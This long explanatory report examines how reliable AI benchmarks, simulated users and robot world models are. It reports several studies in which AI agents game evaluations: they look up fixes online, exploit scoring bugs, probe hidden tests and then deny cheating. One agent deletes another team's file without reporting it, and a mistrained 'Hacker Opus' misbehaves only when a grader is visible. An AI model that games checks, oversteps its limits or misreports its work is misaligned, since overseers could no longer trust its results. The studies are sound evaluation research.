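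OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only the task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username problem and its fix. This prior exposure to tasks, known as contamination, distorts scores most when tests are too strict. A test that fails most correct solutions will still pass a copy of the original fix, so it favours models that have seen that fix.

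OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In the review reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher classed 200 of them as broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

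The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified covers only problems selected because a model struggled with them, while the figure of about 30% for SWE-Bench Pro covers all 731 tasks. Measured against the whole benchmark, at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified's problems were flawed. SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, therefore had a larger share of tasks with known flaws, though OpenAI searched the two benchmarks in different ways.

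The second audit also looked for lenient tests. The engineers chose low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 passes, or a tenth of the benchmark, came from broken tasks. Some may be real solutions by a model that guessed an unstated requirement. Others may be incomplete fixes or original code reproduced from memory, but all of them count equally toward the pass rate.

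Even the number of tasks varies between reports. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch uses 484. Evaluators often leave out problems because some tests don't run reliably on their machines. A model that passes 360 problems scores 75.5% out of 477 and 72.0% out of 500. That 3.5-point difference is more than half of the six-month gain that prompted OpenAI's first audit.

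### Passing without doing the work

Those audits found flaws in what the tests check. An agent that can browse the web, read files and run commands may also be able to find the answers or interfere with the scoring.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this possibility in 2026 with an automated agent that searched for weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks. As the news aggregator daily.dev summarises the study, their agent reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The researchers identified seven recurring types of flaw:

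- no separation between the agent and the program that grades it
- answers stored alongside the tests
- graders that execute text supplied by the agent
- model judges that read unfiltered output
- loose matching of text against the expected answer
- errors in the scoring logic
- trust in results reported by code that the agent controls

On the FieldWorkArena benchmark, an empty response earned full marks because the grader never checked the content. Testing the benchmark with an agent that does nothing would expose such a flaw before anyone published a score. The study shows that an agent could score highly without doing any work, but it does not show that published scores were obtained this way.

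Evaluators have found cases of cheating in their own test records. Because SWE-bench problems come from live projects, an agent with internet access can look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this method in its review of evaluation logs. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security exercises, NIST caught GPT-5 using an online solution three times and o3 once. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew the user did not want it.

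In some recent tests, cheating accounts for a large enough share of passes to distort the average score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every record audited. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times the rate without cheating. Kouremetis cites a cheating rate of only 0.3% in NIST's Cybench logs. This comparison overstates the difference, because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failures, while Kouremetis's is a share of passes. NIST also tested older models.

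Kouremetis then tried telling the models not to cheat. With the harshest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the remaining attempts to cheat shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. He also reports that instructions increased cheating in four models. But each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so a change of two or three runs in 23 could be due to chance.

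### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) ran into the same problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, a statistic people often use to track AI progress. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. A ten-hour horizon means the model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

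Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had previously tested with the same software. In some runs it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs.

| Treatment of a cheating run | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
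| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The standard rule measures how often Sol solves tasks without cheating under METR's test conditions. It may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting cheating as success measures only how often Sol passes.

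Leaving the runs out assumes that, without the cheating, they would have gone about as well as the rest. Rogero (2026) says in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If Sol did, leaving out those runs removed many likely failures and made the estimated horizon too long. The exclusion also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

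The choice of scoring rule can change the apparent trend. The standard rule gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder gives the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had tested earlier, as at least 16 hours, so Sol's result would suggest that progress had paused. The most generous rule gives Sol 270 hours, which would suggest a sudden leap. The two results are about 4.6 doublings apart, so if time horizons double every four months, the scoring rule alone moves Sol along the trend by about a year and a half.

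Using one rule consistently would make the points on a chart more comparable, but Sol's position would still be uncertain. Its interval of 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, and The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The standard rule also depends on METR detecting the cheating. An exploit that METR misses counts as a success, so a model that hides its exploits better could receive a longer horizon without being more capable.

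METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That estimate is reasonable, but it relies on the trend, so it is not evidence that the trend continued.

### How often models game their scores

Several organisations now measure gaming directly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published gaming rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. CheatBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives higher rates. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Gemini and DeepSeek at 75% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking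 how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

Both sources place Claude Opus 5.5 near the honest end and Grok and Gemini near the dishonest end. They differ on whether Grok or Gemini is worse, but they may cover different versions of the models, and the three-point gap on CheatBench is small.

Some of the difference in rates comes from what each test counts. In Gray Swan's test, an agent games a task if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

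CheatBench plants opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the instructions do not expressly forbid using these files, and the agent has to recognise that doing so defeats the purpose of the task. In one case, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at them, then opened the file. Because the shortcuts are planted and not forbidden, models may take them more often than they would in tasks with clear prohibitions. People can also reasonably disagree about whether using an available file is cheating when the instructions don't forbid it.

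*CheatBench* (2026) averages ten categories equally, although they measure different things. Its software category counts a task as positive if any recorded attempt cheats, which gives a higher rate than averaging over attempts. For example, a model that cheats on 20% of independent attempts would cheat at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. The category for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, uses a continuous score for how far the model's answers shift. The overall figure is therefore not strictly the share of tasks on which a model cheated.

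An average of this kind can also hide large differences between tasks. Infobae reports that, in September's results, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports. A different mix of tasks could easily change its rank.

Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and it repeats each variant five times. Repetition reduces random variation within a scenario but doesn't add new kinds of opportunity. If scenarios count equally, each is worth four points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between Opus and Grok is too large for one scenario to explain.

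Rates from other evaluators fall between these extremes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. AISI adds that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so any measured rate depends on how well evaluators can detect cheating.

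None of these percentages measures how much a particular benchmark score is inflated, because a model can attempt to cheat and fail, or cheat on a task it would have solved anyway. The pass rate and honest solve rate that Kouremetis measured on the same runs are a more direct measure of inflation. The CheatBench paper warns that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities. Rogero concludes that more capable models use more sophisticated methods, but that results are mixed on whether they game their scores more often.

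### Training on flawed graders

Flawed graders do more harm when developers use them for training. Models now learn many coding and security skills through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards success. Suppose a training task's tests reject every correct solution. If seven of eight attempts are honest and fail, and the eighth passes by exploiting a flaw in the grader, the algorithm reinforces only the eighth. An overly strict test can therefore teach a model to cheat during training, whereas in an evaluation it would only lower the score.

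In an August 2026 study described by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and co-authors at Anthropic tested how far such lessons spread. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find and called the model "Hacker Opus". It cheated across many graded tasks. One of these recreated the conditions in which, during an evaluation earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

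Outside graded tasks, Hacker Opus behaved much better than earlier research might have suggested. In a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and co-authors, a model trained to write insecure code also began to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler. Hacker Opus was no worse than ordinary Opus on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things when the researchers told it they would grade the task and made a grader visible in its environment.

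If that pattern holds for other models, gaming rates measured on benchmarks overstate how often the same models cheat in ordinary conversation. The rates may better predict cheating in programming work, where people routinely give an agent a test suite and ask it to make the tests pass. The experiment tested one deliberately mistrained model, and its result depends on the model treating graded and ungraded tasks differently. It therefore gives little assurance about how models behave on work that only partly resembles a test.

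Better training environments may reduce the problem. Anthropic reviewed its own models' cybersecurity incidents and could not find a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models. It suggests that changes to its training environments are responsible and offers some evidence. Its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the misbehaviour was, and it has since added tests for it, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

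## Simulated users

A test suite can check an agent's finished work, but an agent that serves customers also has to find out what they want. Testing this requires a conversation, and many benchmarks use a simulated user in place of a real customer. The agent's score then depends partly on how the simulated user behaves.

### One task from τ-bench

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), first released in 2024, tests agents on customer service for an airline and an online shop. In one airline task, the simulated customer receives instructions that the agent never sees. It is to play a traveller who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and who wants the agent to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. The agent has the airline's rules, the current time and a set of tools for reading and changing the database.

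The customer asks to change the flight. The agent calls a tool to retrieve the reservation, a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The rules forbid changing such tickets but allow cancelling them within 24 hours of booking, so the agent can still cancel this one. To succeed, it has to find out that the customer would accept a new booking, then cancel the old reservation and book a flight to San Francisco. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's replies for any information the task required.

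The simulated traveller's behaviour can decide whether the agent passes. If the traveller mentions rebooking in its first message, the agent has little left to find out. If the traveller asks only for a change and gives up when the agent refuses, the database stays as it was and the agent fails.

In τ-bench, the simulated user only talks to the agent. A program scores the agent, and it has the same weaknesses as any scoring script. Other evaluations also have the simulated user rate the agent. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so its conversation and its ratings each need to be compared with those of people.

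### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 adults living in the US, covering all 165 tasks with three conversations per task. They also ran the tasks with 31 different simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in its success came from the customers.

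The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate when they simulated the users, and the most favourable simulator gave it 77.8%. That 14.2-point difference is the largest among 31 simulators, so a typical simulator would inflate the score less. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human gave rates below 63.6%. Their behaviour was not especially realistic, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

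People wrote much less than the simulators. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns.

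Simulators also tended to smooth over the agent's mistakes. When the agent retrieved the wrong booking in an airline task, the human user wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o, playing the same role, apologised and suggested which booking to start with. An agent that deals only with such simulated users gets little practice with missing details or impatience, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle either.

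The human sample may also have been too easy, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject people who were curt or confused, the study understates the difference between people and simulators.

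### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)) / 6.

The first four compare conversational habits: communication style (D1), how much information the user gives and when (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). Each averages several measurements. If a habit has frequency M in the simulator and H in people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, politeness has a frequency of 49.0% when GPT-4o is the simulator and 15.3% in people, so it scores about 48.

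The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate differs between the two kinds of customer. It is the average absolute difference across five bands of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the model's ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of participants compared with one another scored 92.7. A comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that the component scores are more informative than the totals.

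| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Communication style, which accounts for more than two-fifths of DeepSeek's shortfall, includes habits such as using dashes that probably make little difference to whether an agent can book a flight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indices of the 31 simulators, yet the agent's success rate with Claude was as close to its rate with people as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. A developer who only wants to estimate success rates on these tasks could reasonably prefer Claude to DeepSeek. The match may not hold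 on other tasks, though, because Claude behaved quite unlike a human customer.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Asking for realism did not reliably help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

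### Ratings from a simulated customer

After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 was far more generous than participants about how the agent came across. On a three-option question about whether the agent felt human, its average answer was 1.11 steps higher than theirs, or 55% of the scale. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

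Participants also judged success differently from τ-bench's program. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Some of these may be valid solutions that the program did not recognise. In others, the agent may have wrongly claimed to have finished, which participants could not check because they could not see the database. Neither verdict can therefore replace the other. Average survey ratings were almost the same for passes and failures.

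### Changing only the simulated customer

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's score depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o, as the agent, attempted τ-bench's 115 shop tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. Its average success was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that switched its simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two versions of its agent could therefore report a gain of almost nine points without having improved the agent. Run-to-run variation was as high as 3.5 points, so smaller differences between simulators may be noise.

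The researchers then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated users on the same tasks, an overall gap of only 4.8 points. These rates are not comparable with the 67.0% to 75.9% above, because the subset has a much larger share of hard tasks than the full benchmark.

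That small gap hides large errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The absolute error averaged 15.1 percentage points over the six levels.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers sorted them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task would then count as a 0% task. Even if the simulator were perfect, the agent would succeed with people more than 0% of the time on such tasks. When the researchers reran the simulation with an instruction to use fewer polite expressions, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. Chance of this kind cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because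 60% is already below the average for shop tasks and a rerun would be more likely to raise it. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of a gap.

The simulator represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but because each dialect was paired with one race, the study could not separate their effects. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure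 comes from only 22 people.

Among 18-to-34-year-olds in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Giving the simulator a local name and city moved its results closer to those of Indian participants but further from those of Kenyan participants.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and might overlook how it handles misunderstandings. However, some of the human errors come from the experiment itself. Participants followed written instructions about what a stranger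 wanted, and failed the task if they overlooked a condition. Real customers know what they want, though they also mistype order numbers and forget details.

### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that the agent did worse, on average, with people than with most or all of the simulators they compared. The studies differ mainly in their mix of tasks. The balanced subset gave the hardest tasks a sixth of the weight, and the simulator underestimated the agent's performance on those tasks, which offset much of its overestimation elsewhere. The full benchmark contains a larger share of easier tasks. For participants outside the US, Seshadri and colleagues consistently found overestimates on the two easiest levels, so results on a benchmark dominated by such tasks would tend to be inflated overall.

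Zhou and colleagues' calibration error also does not measure the direction of errors, so a low figure would not show whether a simulator was too harsh on hard tasks and too lenient on easy ones. The studies also used different agents. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a standard amount, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the tasks and the customers.

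### Training against simulated users

A simulated user's habits matter more when a model trains on conversations with it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if the simulated user tends to agree with the model's mistakes, training can reward the model for winning approval instead of solving the problem.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether gains from such training carry over to people. They trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users. One was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Two language-model judges read each conversation and the user's hidden goal, then supplied the reward. The judges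 and the training method stayed the same, so differences between the trained assistants came from the simulators.

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the simulator based on real messages, which the assistant had not trained with, it scored 72.9, 12 points more than the untrained version's 60.9.

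Next, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. The large rise in the proxy score brought no detectable benefit, though a small one remains possible. The assistant trained with the other simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one. Both trained assistants had the same judges, so flaws in the judges alone cannot explain why only one improved.

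A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but enlarging the simulator based on real messages did help. When that simulator grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate over the untrained version rose from 68.4% to 75.0% on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Separate models judged the responses, so this is weaker evidence than the human study.

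These results seem to conflict with the low USI of UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested. It too had learned from real chatbot users, yet it scored only 62.0 on τ-bench and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. But in open conversation a simulator mainly has to react as people do, whereas in τ-bench it must also keep to a detailed script. A simulator that is good for training a writing assistant may therefore be useless for testing an airline agent.

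Training agents with simulated users can help, and the simulation doesn't always need to be elaborate. *UserRL*, a training framework from 2025, used mostly cooperative simulated users, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that tests with real people confirmed its gains. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained agents in eight environments with a purpose-built simulator. Its agents outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user in tests with nine unfamiliar user models. This shows that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator, but the nine user models were also simulators and may share habits that people lack.

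Much of the reported progress in customer service has the same limitation. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's success on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, from 40.7% to 79.5%. It based the reward on the final state of a database instead of a judge's opinion, so the model could not gain merely by sounding convincing. But τ²-bench's customers are simulated, so the result doesn't establish how much of the gain would remain with real people.

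### What simulation is good for

Simulated users are repeatable, spare people from dealing with a half-trained system, and can cover situations that are hard to stage with volunteers. τ²-bench includes 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can operate tools as well as talk, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers, which only two of the 11 earlier benchmarks in its comparison had. If an agent fails with a patient, well-informed simulated user, the problem is worth fixing before anyone recruits participants.

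Zhou and colleagues defend simulation for broad comparisons of agents because a simulator that raises every agent's score equally leaves their ranking unchanged. But an agent that is good at drawing out missing information gains little from that skill when simulated customers volunteer everything, so a simulator can underrate it relative to a competitor. Neither of the τ-bench studies had people test more than one agent, so they don't show how often simulated rankings are correct.

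As a compromise, the researchers propose comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Developers would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. They need this check before claiming that an agent will solve a given share of customers' problems, that customers will like using it, or that it serves different groups equally well. They also need it before claiming that training improved an agent if the reward came from conversations with a simulator.

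## Physical simulators, learned world models and property predictors

Testing a robot takes even more effort than testing a customer service agent, because someone has to supervise the robot and put every object back after each attempt. Robotics researchers therefore replace the robot's surroundings with a simulator, much as a simulated user replaces a customer. A policy trained in a simulator may come to rely on errors in the simulated physics. Chemists run a similar risk when they search for new drugs using models that predict a molecule's properties.

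### Scoring one attempt

Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate. In a hand-built simulator, programmers specify the shape, weight and friction of every object. The simulator draws the scene as a camera would see it, and the robot's policy chooses a movement. The simulator calculates where everything ends up and draws the next image. It stores the exact position of each object, so it can check success by comparing the positions of the bowl and the plate. LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks for robot arms, works this way.

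A learned world model replaces the programmed physics with a video generator trained on recordings of robots, so nobody has to model each object by hand. The generator starts from an image of the scene. Each time the policy chooses a movement, the generator produces the next few frames, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) recorded about 600 short episodes for each real task, which took one person around six hours.

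But a video contains no record of where the bowl is, so a second model has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma et al., 2026) ran an image classifier on every generated frame and counted an attempt as a success if the classifier accepted any one of them. This rule is sensitive to rare mistakes. If a classifier wrongly accepted one frame in 1,000, independently each time, a failed attempt lasting 300 frames would pass 26% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in similar frames, which would lower that figure, but a policy in training could still earn a reward by producing a single misleading frame.

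*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to score a robot policy's attempts in video generated by a world model. GPT-4o sees one frame per second and awards 0 to 5 points. The scale allows for faults in the video, such as an object that vanishes. An attempt earns 2 points if the robot only gets near the right object, and 3 if the world model breaks down just as the robot touches it, because the policy may have been about to succeed. This is sensible for a policy that has never trained in the world model, but a policy trained on these scores could gain a point by touching objects in ways that break the video.

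### How small errors build up

A world model usually learns to predict the next frame from real frames. During an evaluation, it predicts from frames it generated itself, so errors in earlier frames carry over into later ones.

Suppose a learned world model adds 0.1 mm of error to a cup's predicted position at every step, always in the same direction. The existing error also grows by 5% per step, because the model is working from a slightly wrong image. After 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten frames per second, the predicted cup is about 26 cm from where it should be. Without the 5% growth, the error would be 1 cm. If the existing error shrank by 5% per step, the total would level off near 2 mm. The policy adds to the divergence because it chooses its next movement from the wrong image and may reach for a place where the real cup would not be.

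Training a model on frames it generated itself reduces the drift. Davies and colleagues tested this on ten recorded episodes of 61 to 105 seconds, giving their model only the first frame and the robot's actions. When the model had been trained only on short clips, image quality fell by 18.3 decibels between the start and the end, meaning the squared error per pixel grew about 68-fold. Training on whole episodes cut the fall to 8.4 decibels. A memory that keeps the opening scene, a few older frames and the most recent ones cut it to 6.0 decibels, about a fourfold growth in error.

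This kind of practice can also teach a model to ignore the robot's actions. For example, a recording may show a gripper closing on a cup. If the model's own frame puts the cup two centimetres to the left, the same movement should miss, but the next recorded frame still shows the gripper holding the cup. Jeon and colleagues therefore mix self-generated frames with recorded ones. On video from the robot's wrist camera, their method had an error of 231.0 on a standard measure of video quality, compared with 258.5 without the self-generated frames and 294.0 without the recorded ones.

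World models also tend to predict success when a robot would fail, because most recordings show a robot succeeding. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing models on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. All six followed the robot's actions less accurately in the failed attempts, and for one of them the error was 60% higher. Tu and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards the successful outcomes they have learned. A world model with this bias would overrate weak policies, which fail most often.

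To correct the bias, the researchers altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early, and trained a world model called HF-WM to predict the results. No video of these altered attempts existed, so they rewarded the model for following the actions and for physical plausibility, which Gemini 3.7 Flash judged. With the plausibility reward alone, the model tended to produce nearly motionless scenes or movements that contradicted the actions. It was gaming the evaluator, since a motionless scene breaks few laws of physics. With both rewards, the model's error was almost the same for successful and failed attempts.

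### An agent that learned the wrong game

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber describe the best-known case of a policy exploiting a learned simulator. They used a version of Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained an agent entirely inside that model.

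The world model assigns probabilities to several possible next moments and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and measured how long each agent survived, on average, in the learned game and in the real one.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
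| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the learned game. In the real game it did slightly worse than an agent moving at random, which averaged 210.

Part of the explanation is that the learned game was too easy. At any given moment a monster is unlikely to fire, so a model that nearly always picks the most likely outcome rarely produces a fireball. Any agent would do well in that game, even without learning to exploit it. But the researchers also saw agents move in ways that stopped fireballs from forming or made them disappear as they formed. The agent received the world model's internal state as an input, which probably made such tricks easier to find.

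More noise made the tricks unreliable. A movement that prevents a fireball in one random draw may fail in the next, but dodging works in both, so training favours dodging. The noise also produced more fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the agent trained in it did best in the real game. At 1.30, the learned game seems to have become too erratic for the agent to learn as much.

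The noise did not correct the world model's mistakes, and scores in the learned game did not show which temperature to choose. The agent that scored highest in the learned game was the worst of the five in the real game, so a developer could identify the best agent only by testing them there.

### Three measures of agreement

Researchers who validate a simulator usually run several policies both in it and in a reference environment, then compare the results. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If xᵢ is policy i's simulated score, yᵢ is its reference score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

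r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, even if every simulated score is far too high. The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores, so it depends only on their order.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious a simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these values over all policies, so a perfect ranking gives 0.

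Consider four invented policies.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 10% |
| B | 35% | 30% |
| C | 82% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 80% |

The simulated scores average 51% and the real ones 47.5%. With scores in percentage points, the numerator of the Pearson formula is 3,220 and the two sums of squares in the denominator are 3,314 and 3,275, so r = 3,220 / √(3,314 × 3,275) = 0.98. Yet C scores highest in the simulator, while D's real score is 10 points higher than C's. The correlation is high mainly because the simulator separates the two weak policies from the two strong ones, which is easy.

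The rank correlation of 0.80 indicates a ranking error, but it would be the same if C and D differed by only one point. MMRV reflects the size of the difference. The largest violation is 0.10 for both C and D and zero for A and B, so the average is 0.05. Adding more weak policies in the correct order would lower that average, even though the developer would still choose the wrong policy. For someone who wants only the best policy, the most useful figure is the real success lost by following the simulator's choice, which is 10 points in this example.

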